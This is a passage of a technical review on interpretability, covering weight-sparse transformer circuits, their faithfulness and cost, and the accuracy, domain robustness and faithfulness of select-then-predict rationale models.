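A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each position in the list is a channel. Every layer reads from the channels and adds its results back to them. Attention heads move information between tokens, and units called neurons process one token at a time. In a dense model with 2,048 channels, each neuron reads all of them, but if only one weight in 100 is nonzero, it reads about 20.

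Many researchers think dense networks represent more concepts than they have neurons or channels, by spreading each concept over many of them and letting the concepts overlap. They call this superposition. According to a 2026 article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, all the concepts would then have to pass through the same limited set of channels, so two concepts that never occur together could have a large connection between them that does nothing useful. Even someone with a perfect list of the model's concepts couldn't easily tell these "interference weights" from the ones that matter.

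The main advantage of sparse weights, according to Leo Gao's note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, is that a weight of zero can't interfere with anything. He considers having to train a new model a drawback, but accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers modelled on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on Python code that larger OpenAI models had written. Most had eight layers and could read 256 tokens at a time. Each training step starts as usual, with a gradient and an update to every weight. The method then keeps the k largest entries of each weight matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero:

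$$W\leftarrow \mathrm{top}_k\,(W+\Delta W)$$

k starts at the total number of weights in the matrix and falls steadily to its target over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models.

Suppose a matrix may keep two of its four weights, which are currently 0.9, −0.05, 0 and 0. An update changes them to 0.88, −0.04, 0.06 and 0.01. The third weight is now larger in magnitude than the second, so the matrix becomes 0.88, 0, 0.06 and 0. A deleted weight can return this way because the method still computes its gradient.

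Unlike hard-concrete gates with a fixed penalty, the top-k rule lets the designer set the number of remaining weights directly. It also gives the network the same weights in training as at test time. The rule is cruder in that every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights, whereas gates can keep more in the layers that need them.

Gao and colleagues compared the two on a small language-modelling task, and the gates had a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity, even with a modification meant to help them. Under a strong penalty, the gated model had tended to shut off all its weights and stop learning, so the researchers set a minimum value for the penalty term.

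The models also limit activations, so that only about a quarter at each point may be nonzero. Each neuron keeps at least four weights on each side where possible, because neurons with fewer tend to become permanently inactive. One table is deliberately left dense. It adjusts the next-token prediction using only the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise common token pairs.

### Searching for one task's circuit

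A model that keeps one weight in 100 still has far too many connections to read at once, so Gao and colleagues study one task at a time. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one task, it has to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they look for the smallest circuit that can still do it. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one of the model's main channels. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node i gets a learned number τ<sub>i</sub>, which switches it on or off:

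$$\tilde x_i=m_i\,x_i+(1-m_i)\,\mu_i,\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\tau_i>0\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the node's activation and μ<sub>i</sub> is its average over the training text. A removed node always outputs its average, so it carries no information about the current prompt, but later layers still receive a typical value. The mask is the same for every prompt. The search adjusts only the numbers τ, not the model's weights, to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node that stays on.

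The on-off switch has no usable gradient, so the search uses a variant of the straight-through estimator that replaces the switch with a sigmoid when computing the gradient. τ always stays between −1 and 1, where the slope of a standard sigmoid is between 0.20 and 0.25, so a node that is off can easily come back on.

Afterwards, Gao and colleagues keep just enough nodes to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The search is sensitive to its settings, which they tuned by running it 256 times for each combination of model and task. They also rescale the pruned model's outputs to correct its confidence, but say they are not sure this is principled.

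### Closing a quotation mark

In the code `print("hello`, the next token should be `")`. If the string had opened with a single quotation mark, it would be `')`. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

First, two neurons in the earliest layer read the opening token. One is positive for both single and double quotation marks, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it distinguishes the two.

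A later attention head carries this information to the end of the string. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and copies a "value" from wherever they match best. In this head, the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark and copies its type. The model then predicts `")` if the value is positive and `')` if it is negative.

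Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant by replacing it with a fixed number on ordinary training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. So the claim is a good approximation, but it isn't exactly true outside the task.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and only nine of them belong to this circuit. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training text. For the others, a label like "quote detector" describes what the node does in this task, and the node may do something else in other code.

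### A failure that the circuit predicted

The second circuit predicts whether a list closes with `]` or, if the list is nested, with `]]`. Some channels are active at every opening bracket, and an attention head averages their signal over all the tokens so far. This average represents the nesting depth. A second head predicts `]]` if the average exceeds a threshold.

Someone who knows this can see how to make the model fail, because an average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. In ten tokens, a flat list with one bracket has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2. But if the nested list is 40 tokens long, its average is 0.05, lower than the short flat list's, and the model should wrongly predict a single bracket.

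The full, unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, and its failures correlated with the strength of the signal. Gao and colleagues also put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, which made the model predict `]]`. Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists. This is probably the most convincing result in their paper, because they used the circuit to learn something about the full network that they hadn't used to find the circuit.

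The bracket circuit took more manual work than the first one. The researchers removed parts that seemed redundant, including 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, and rescaled others to compensate. For a third task, tracking whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string, they could describe the route the information takes but not every node on it. They picked these three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each task took about a day of researcher time.

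### Sixteen times smaller

Across the 20 tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. The circuits are sufficient, because the model can still do the task when every node outside the circuit outputs its average. They also seem necessary, because performance on the task collapsed when Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit.

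Sparser weights give smaller circuits but a worse language model. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed eases this trade-off. The loss falls and the circuits shrink, since the same number of connections spreads over more nodes.

Circuit size is only a stand-in for how well people can understand a model. Gao and colleagues also tested how well the circuits work if each node can take only two values, which would make the nodes easier to describe. This worked better in models with more nonzero weights, the opposite of the result for circuit size. Training for longer lowered the loss on code but usually made the circuits bigger.

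### Circuits the full network may not use

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on short stories in simple English. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

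Drori then tested the search on a nonsense task. In sentences such as "when Rita went home, …", the next word should normally be "she". Drori instead searched for a circuit that predicts "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's, a rule that wouldn't help a language model predict text. The search found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for the normal pronoun task. A small, accurate circuit is therefore weak evidence that the full network works the same way.

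This resembles encoding in select-then-predict models. The mask is the same for every prompt, so it can't encode the answer to a particular one. But the search tries a huge number of masks and keeps one with which the pruned network gives the right answers, and it can build a mechanism out of parts that the original network uses for other things. In one of Drori's circuits, a node responded to women's names in the pruned model and to men's names in the original.

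Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged …", where the right answer is "him". The two names in the search data always had different genders, so a circuit could get the same answers by matching the gender of the first name or taking the opposite of the second. Drori then tried sentences with two names of the same gender, where only the first rule works, and the full network was right 81% of the time. Of 100 searches with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that used only the second rule and were almost always wrong on the same-gender sentences.

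Drori's results may overstate the problem for the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average. Using zero makes the circuits smaller, and Drori suspects it also makes them less faithful. When Drori used averages, even matching a pronoun to a name took around 100 nodes. Drori also found that pruned models can perform misleadingly well because the final normalisation layer amplifies a weak signal once most of the other activity is gone. Preventing this amplification helped in one model and made things worse in another.

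Drori attributes the problem to the search and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger than for most, since predictions based on it held in the unpruned model. For the 17 tasks whose circuits nobody analysed by hand, the evidence is mainly the circuits' size and the two removal tests. Gao and colleagues concede that removal is an imperfect test and that their circuits would fail a stricter one, in which removed nodes take values from other, randomly chosen texts.

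### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights without choosing a task. They set a single weight to zero and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change. A language model then uses those places to write up to 100 short Python functions, each a candidate rule for when the weight matters.

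To score a rule, they delete the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and measure how much of the lost performance returns. This share is the recovery. Then they do the reverse, restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply, and call the share that returns the inverse. The score is

$$\mathrm{score}=\min(\text{recovery},\ 1-\text{inverse})$$

A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. A weight counts as explained if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. One weight in the OpenAI model scored almost perfectly with the rule "the current word is `import` or `from`". Deleting the weight raised the average loss by 0.00042, and restoring it only at those two words recovered all the lost performance.

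They tested the OpenAI model, a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. The last column counts only weights whose rule reliably passed on ten further samples of text:

| Model | Passes on the text used to write the rule | Passes on new text | Passes reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
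| Stories, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Stories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the share of reliably explained weights from 1.5% in the dense model to 9.6% in the sparse one. Python is full of fixed words and symbols, which probably makes weights easier to explain with simple rules. Pythia was trained on a much broader range of text, so the comparison with it doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity.

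Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they count weights that are zero as explained. About 99% of the OpenAI model's weights are zero and have no effect. Of the nonzero weights, 85% failed the strict test.

Some of these failures may come from the rules rather than the weights. Almost all the rules depend on one word or its immediate neighbours, and none can express a condition like "inside an open string". The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. A rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. For example, a neuron that responds to numbers had nine incoming weights, with separate rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. These rules are more detailed than the label "detects digits",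 but they don't explain what the model does with the digits.

### What sparse training costs

According to Gao and colleagues, a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Much of this comes from the hardware. Graphics chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, but they can't skip much work when the zeros are scattered. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units for dense blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Training takes extra computing power because the method needs a gradient for every weight, including the deleted ones.

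Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models of this kind ever to match dense ones, and they rule out training a leading model this way. They would like to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Their models have at most tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they found it hard to go further while keeping the circuits readable. Much larger models of this kind don't seem to have appeared in 2026. In a November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still describe going beyond that size as a challenge.

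Leaving the weights dense and making only the activations sparse takes less compute. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does this by letting only a few neurons in each layer activate for any token. Most neurons then respond to a single concept, and a moderate increase in width makes up for the loss in performance. But the dense weights between those neurons could still contain interference, which Gao wanted to avoid.

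### Carrying circuits over to a dense model

Since large models will stay dense, Gao and colleagues tried to use a sparse model as an interpretable counterpart to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, one before each attention or neuron layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back.

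The training adds three terms to the usual loss. The first is the conversion error. The other two use runs that start in one model, cross a bridge, and finish in the other, and they measure how far the resulting prediction is from the dense model's. These terms are meant to make the two models compute the same thing at each stage, instead of only agreeing at the end. Runs that cross several times would be a stronger check, but there are too many combinations to train on.

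They tested this on a four-layer dense model. In its sparse counterpart, they found the channel that records the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and sent the change through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that is strongly negative on lines that should end in a colon. The dense model's prediction again moved in the expected direction, but by less.

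These are two edits in one small model, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. An edit can also work when the two models don't share a mechanism, as long as the bridge finds a direction in the dense model that affects the quotation mark. For large models, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse counterpart on a narrow range of text, such as examples of deception, which would require far fewer resources than covering everything the model can do.

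Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, skip the second model. They take a weight matrix W from a finished dense model and approximate it by the product of two sparse matrices:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}_h\,\|hW-hAB\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|A\|_0+\|B\|_0\le K$$

Here h is a typical input to the matrix, taken from a small sample of text, and K is the total number of nonzero entries allowed. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. Ranking these units by their effect on a task and keeping the top ones gives a circuit.

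Replacing all 48 attention and neuron matrices in the smallest version of GPT-2 at first gave a loss of 3.90, because the errors added up across layers. Further training of the nonzero values lowered the loss to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the method of Gao and colleagues, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens of text, less than 1% of the 2.9 billion used for the sparse training.

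On two of four tasks, the circuits from the two methods were about the same size. On the other two, removing the circuit from the sparsely trained model hardly hurt its performance, while the decomposition still gave working circuits. The sparsely trained model's circuits may be at fault, or the model may never have learned the tasks properly.

However, both models kept about a third of their weights, far more than the one in 1,000 that made the OpenAI circuits readable. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which method would work better at that sparsity. The further training also makes the adjusted model weaker evidence of how GPT-2 works. It lowers the loss on text rather than the difference from GPT-2's outputs, so the adjusted model could predict text equally well through different computations.

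Yan and colleagues also decomposed single matrices in larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B. The resulting circuits again needed fewer connections than those from methods that train a replacement for part of the model. Exact decompositions with dense factors needed more connections, so the advantage comes from the sparsity. However, one matrix out of hundreds is a small part of a model. Among six of the highest-ranked units in a GPT-2 circuit for comparing numbers, four responded to numbers or quantities, one to syntax and one to names.

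### Whether dense networks need untangling

All of this work assumes that ordinary networks are too tangled to interpret. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire disputed this in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition, and that most neurons in modern dense models have a recognisable function. For instance, a famous neuron in an image model that responds to both animal faces and the fronts of cars may simply detect pointed shapes. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now says that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

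Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimate of about 90% for Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model. Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative sides separately, and Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. But other work supports the general direction. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a dense model's computation can be described as sparsely with plain neurons as with the features that researchers usually train a second network to extract. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that short descriptions can predict when a neuron will be active.

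If this holds up, it narrows the case for sparse weights but doesn't eliminate it. A neuron can have a clear meaning even when its thousands of connections are too hard to interpret, and in the dense models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, almost no single weight had a reliable explanation. Those models were much smaller than the ones that impressed Cammarata, so larger dense models might do better. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raised a different concern in the Hindustan Times, that it will be hard to guarantee that a description covers everything a neuron does. Sparse weights help by leaving fewer connections to check, but most of the remaining weights in the OpenAI model still have no reliable explanation.

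Two leading groups have given up complete explanations as their main goal. At Google DeepMind, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were moving from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems where they can measure progress. Anthropic's team had long tried to break models down into readable parts and describe how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that the team now favours safety work that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses some of these tools for monitoring, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

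Anthropic's experience comes mostly from dense models, so it doesn't show whether sparse training works. Urgency also partly explains the change, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But sparse training hasn't overcome the difficulty that Lindsey describes, and might not even with unlimited computing power. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be enormous, and perhaps readable only with the help of other AI systems. They also allow that some of what large models do may have no simple description.

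## What a limit on selection costs in accuracy

Training with sparse weights takes far more computation. Gates on the input add little, but they hide part of the text from the predictor, which may make its answers worse. Brinner and Zarrieß list lower accuracy among the common faults of select-then-predict models. Bastings and colleagues aimed to match a full-text model using only part of the text, and came close. Accuracy alone can't show whether the selected words contain enough evidence, because the selector can encode the answer in its choice of words.

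### Two bits, one shown

Suppose an input consists of two bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. A model that reads both bits is always right. If the selector can pass on only one bit and always picks the first, the predictor's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, because the second bit is as likely to match the first as to differ from it.

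But the selector reads both bits, so it can compute the label. If it passes on the first bit when the label is 1 and the second bit when the label is 0, the predictor can determine the label from which bit it receives, with 100% accuracy.

Negation can create the same structure in words:

| Review | Bits | Label | Word shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| very good | 0, 1 | positive (1) | very |
| not bad | 1, 0 | positive (1) | not |
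| not good | 1, 1 | negative (0) | good |
| very bad | 0, 0 | negative (0) | bad |

The predictor learns to call a review positive when the selected word is "very" or "not", and negative when it is "good" or "bad". Its predictions are always correct, but a reader sees "good" as the reason for a negative one. Under Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding, any one-word selection that doesn't encode gives 50% accuracy here.

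If the only reviews are "very good" and "very bad", the second word is enough, and a selector can reach 100% accuracy by always showing that word, without encoding the answer in the mask. High accuracy from little text can therefore mean either that little text is enough or that the mask encodes the answer.

Low accuracy is ambiguous too. If the selector gets stuck on "very" in these simpler reviews, accuracy is 50%, although the limit allowed the right word. So when accuracy falls below the full-text model's, the limit may have removed needed evidence, or training may have failed to find evidence that was still available. Accuracy also drops when a designer blocks a code, from 100% to 50% in the XOR example. In that case, the drop comes from the limit, whose effect on accuracy the code had masked.

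### Film sentences and sentence pairs

Bastings and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy on the film sentences of the sentiment treebank, which are sorted into five classes. A network that read the full text classified 47.4% of the test sentences correctly. With about 40% of the text, HardKuma got 45.84% right and the Bernoulli model, their version of the 2016 design, got 42.22%.

HardKuma thus lost 1.6 points and the Bernoulli model 5.2. Both kept similar amounts of text, so the limit itself can't explain the 3.6-point difference. The Bernoulli model probably picked worse words because its gradients are noisier. HardKuma's partly open gates may also have helped. On beer reviews, HardKuma again had the lower error when both models kept little text, and their errors became more similar as they kept more.

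A second experiment used the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), where the task is to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The baseline model compares every word of the premise with every word of the hypothesis. With a HardKuma gate on the link between each pair of words, only 8.5% of the links stayed open, and accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.5%. But the gates removed links rather than words. A ten-word premise and an eight-word hypothesis have 80 links, and the roughly seven that stay open could still involve nearly every word of the hypothesis. The small loss is therefore weak evidence about how much accuracy falls when words are hidden.

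Guerreiro and Martins tested a stricter limit with SPECTRA, their deterministic method. It could keep at most four links on SNLI and six on MNLI, a similar dataset with longer premises. When the predictor also received the whole premise, the F1 scores were 0.85 on SNLI and 0.75 on MNLI, close to an unrestricted model's 0.86 and 0.74. When the predictor had access to the premise only through the links, the scores fell to 0.82 and 0.68.

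Allowing up to one link per word, instead of four or six in total, brought the stricter version back to 0.85 and 0.73, which suggests that the tight budget did remove evidence. Even the stricter version doesn't fully exclude unlinked words, however. The vectors passed along the links come from a network that processes the whole premise, so a linked word's vector also carries information about its neighbours. Excluding unlinked words completely might lower accuracy further.

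### How the cost changes with the budget

Guerreiro and Martins also varied the share of words that SPECTRA could select. Each of these F1 scores comes from one run, except the full-text scores, which are averages over five runs. The film sentences have only two classes here.

| Dataset | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences | 0.578 | 0.726 | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.83 |
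| News | 0.870 | 0.903 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.93 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.891 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.90 |
| Hotel reviews, location | 0.875 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.895 | 0.87 |

The number of words a percentage gives the predictor depends on the length of the text. Two percent is less than one word of a 20-word sentence but six words of a 300-word review. The film sentences show the effect of losing evidence, since the score rises steeply at first as more words are selected and levels off at around two words.

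The IMDB score barely changes, which may be because long reviews tend to repeat their verdict, so a few words are enough. The selector may also be encoding the label in its choice of mask, since longer reviews offer many more masks to choose from. These scores are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

On hotel reviews, SPECTRA did slightly better than the full-text network at most budgets. Removing irrelevant text may have helped, but the test set has only 200 reviews, so the gain at the 20% budget is about five reviews.

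### Reviews from other domains

A selector learns from its training texts which words matter, but different words may matter in other kinds of text. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* tested this for HardKuma and for FRESH, which takes its selections from a separately trained classifier. One group of datasets had sentences from film reviews, IMDB reviews and Yelp reviews, and the other had Amazon reviews of digital music, groceries and musical instruments. The researchers trained on each dataset and tested on the other two in its group, which gives 12 pairs of training and test datasets.

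HardKuma did not differ significantly from a full-text recurrent network in nine pairs, and FRESH did not differ significantly from a full-text BERT model in five pairs. The table gives some of the scores behind these counts (F1 out of 100, averaged over five runs). Here, FRESH scores words by attention scaled by its gradient.

| Trained on | Tested on | Full text, recurrent | HardKuma | Full text, BERT | FRESH |
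|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Yelp | 96.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 84.5 | 73.3 | 88.6 | 78.0 |
| Yelp | Film sentences | 80.4 | 72.4 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 41.0 | 47.2 | 91.0 | 87.8 |
| Film sentences | Yelp | 68.7 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Groceries | Instruments | 55.9 | 57.4 | 64.5 | 63.8 |

The counts overstate how well HardKuma did. It beat the full-text network when trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, but both had failed, since random guessing would score about 50 on that two-class task. FRESH scored higher than HardKuma in 11 of the 12 pairs, mainly because it uses BERT. The exception was training on Yelp and testing on film sentences, where FRESH scored 27.5 points below full-text BERT.

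On the Amazon reviews, HardKuma stayed within 1.6 points of the full-text network in all six pairs. For models trained on Yelp, however, the gap to the full-text network was much larger in a new domain, growing from 3.6 points on Yelp to 11.2 on IMDB for HardKuma and from 2.9 to 10.6 for FRESH. The researchers suspect that HardKuma learned more domain-specific words because the Yelp training set is very large.

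One of their examples shows how this can happen. For the review "Work great and sound good", classifiers trained on musical instruments or digital music gave more weight to "sound good", while a classifier trained on groceries focused mostly on "Work great". A select-then-predict model discards the words it ranks low, whereas a full-text model can still use them.

### Texts from later years

Zhao and colleagues studied the same question across time periods by training models on older texts, then testing them on texts from the same period and from two later ones. The table gives F1 on texts from the training period and the latest period.

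| Dataset | Full text, recurrent | HardKuma | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 84.4 → 79.4 | 81.9 → 77.4 | 80.4 → 77.7 |
| Short factual claims (X-FACT) | 34.3 → 30.0 | 9.9 → 12.5 | 22.0 → 20.6 |
| Possible misinformation (FactCheck) | 55.6 → 49.8 | 47.3 → 41.9 | 50.5 → 43.2 |
| Digital music | 66.4 → 54.4 | 65.8 → 52.1 | 43.0 → 39.0 |
| Groceries | 67.4 → 67.0 | 63.5 → 62.7 | 48.9 → 51.5 |
| Yelp, five classes | 39.1 → 43.2 | 19.4 → 20.0 | 32.8 → 34.7 |

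The gap between the models that select text and the full-text network grew little over time. HardKuma's gap never grew by more than 3.5 points, and SPECTRA's never by more than 2.2. The large gaps already existed in the training period.

Some of the losses are too large to be explained by missing text. On FactCheck, HardKuma kept 78.5% of the words and still lost 8.3 points. On X-FACT, where its answers hardly varied, it kept 43.6% of the words and lost 24.4 points. SPECTRA ran without its word budget, which may explain its losses on the Amazon reviews.

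FRESH, again with scaled attention, lost less than this in most cases, and on FactCheck it slightly outscored full-text BERT. On three of the six datasets, the gap between FRESH and BERT widened over time by 2 to 3 points, for example from 7.4 to 10.3 on groceries. Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that time affects FRESH no more than it affects BERT is therefore true only of the other three.

### Misleading sentences

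A limit on selection could also protect the predictor by keeping distracting text away from it. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* by adding to each test input a sentence that doesn't change the right answer. For instance, they might add "The tea looks horrible" to a positive beer review.

They compared a full-text BERT model with SPECTRA and with VIB, which trains on random masks and keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring words or sentences at test time. They did not include HardKuma. In three of the tasks, SPECTRA and VIB select whole sentences: FEVER (checking a claim against a passage), MultiRC (judging proposed answers) and SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage). The table gives F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the rest, before and after the attack.

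| Task | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, look | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotels, cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the selecting models are generally more robust on four of the five tasks, because their scores fall less under attack. But those scores also start lower, and under attack the full-text model still scores best on SQuAD, while the models hardly differ on MultiRC. Selection gives a clear advantage only on beer reviews and, for VIB, on FEVER.

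Whether selection helps depends on whether the selector skips the added sentence. In the beer reviews, VIB selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from added sentences about tea 20.5% of the time. In the hotel reviews, it selected "dirty" or "clean" from an added sentence about a car 98.5% of the time. The hotel task is about cleanliness, so the selector has learned to select these words, and the predictor then receives little else to outweigh them. Position also mattered on SQuAD, where VIB scored 72.1 with the misleading sentence at the end of the passage and 40.9 with it at the start.

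Training can reduce the problem. Chen and colleagues inserted random Wikipedia sentences into the FEVER training texts and penalised VIB for selecting them. Its accuracy under attack rose from 82.6% to 87.0%, and its accuracy on normal texts barely changed.

However, a model's selection can change even when its accuracy doesn't. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) describes attacks that change which words a model selects without changing its prediction. Making the predictions more robust did not effectively protect the selections.

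### Language models that see only the evidence

All these models are small by today's standards. The closest measurement with large language models is in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025). Elbakian and Carton gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro a few worked examples and asked them to classify 300 texts from each of five datasets. The models received the full document, only the evidence that human annotators had marked, or the document without that evidence. Each cell gives GPT-4's accuracy, then Gemini's.

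| Dataset | Full document | Evidence only | Evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 0.893 / 0.892 | 0.827 / 0.797 | 0.663 / 0.666 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.843 / 0.820 | 0.907 / 0.890 | 0.633 / 0.587 |
| WikiAttack (abusive comments) | 0.777 / 0.703 | 0.917 / 0.901 | 0.533 / 0.563 |
| Evidence Inference (treatment effects) | 0.809 / 0.767 | 0.920 / 0.893 | 0.721 / 0.698 |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 0.733 / 0.787 | 0.850 / 0.863 | 0.677 / 0.687 |

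Both models scored 6 to 20 points higher with less text on four of the five datasets, but 7 to 10 points lower on MultiRC, whose questions draw on several sentences.

The gains don't show that gates would help a language model, because the annotators chose the passages to support the correct label. In WikiAttack, only the abusive comments have marked evidence, so an empty selection probably reveals the label, much as in the XOR example. At test time, a trained selector has to find the evidence from the text alone. The experiment does suggest that short, well-chosen evidence is often enough for a large model.

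Asking GPT-4 to quote its evidence before answering changed its accuracy by −3.4 to +7.9 points, but this setup doesn't limit what the model reads.

Both models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a test of select-then-predict gates on the language models of 2026. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues defend the use of small models, arguing that they are sufficient for simple classification tasks and take fewer resources to tune on a single dataset, and that their rationales could then be used to train larger models.

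### How much of the loss comes from training

The sentence-selection results of Chen and colleagues roughly separate the accuracy lost to missing evidence from the accuracy lost to poor selection. On normal SQuAD passages, VIB scored 77.1, which was 10.1 points below the full-text model. When Chen and colleagues trained a version of VIB that also learned from the sentences containing the answer, the score rose to 86.5, only 0.7 below the full-text model. Most of the original loss therefore came from failing to find the right sentence. The same change recovered 2.4 of the 2.9 points lost on FEVER and 3.3 of the 5.3 lost on MultiRC. However, the extra supervision also made the models more vulnerable to misleading sentences.

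HardKuma's results on classifying film sentences into two classes support the same conclusion. Guerreiro and Martins carefully tuned their version, which scored 0.80 with 15% of the words, while the version in the out-of-domain study scored 0.776 with 56.8%.

Remedies for bad joint training can also help on one dataset and hurt on another. Brinner and Zarrieß tested the 2016 design with and without an adversary that reads the unselected words. The adversary raised the classification score from 0.930 to 0.955 on film reviews but lowered it from 0.753 to 0.703 on biology abstracts. They warn that results on the abstracts vary a lot between runs, so part of that drop may be due to chance.

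A predictor can fail even with suitable evidence. Guerreiro and Martins tested a SPECTRA model on pairs of sentences that share many words, but where the second doesn't follow from the first. The model almost always answered that it did follow, and its accuracy was 1.2% or lower on each type of pair. After they added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The selected links looked much the same as before, so the predictor had learned to use them differently.

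None of these text experiments measures how much accuracy a model loses when it cannot use a code. The digit experiments of Jethani and colleagues give some idea of this loss for images. REAL-X, which blocks arbitrary codes by training its predictor on random masks, was 4 points less accurate than a network that saw the full image. Blocking such codes therefore did little harm to accuracy on this task, as long as the selector could keep more than one pixel.

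## How to test whether a selection is faithful

A test of faithfulness has to measure something other than the predictor's accuracy, because accuracy doesn't reveal encoding, as the XOR example showed. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* nevertheless recommends accuracy as a measure of rationale quality, and calls select-then-predict models "inherently faithful" because their predictors train only on rationales.

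### Overlap with the words people mark

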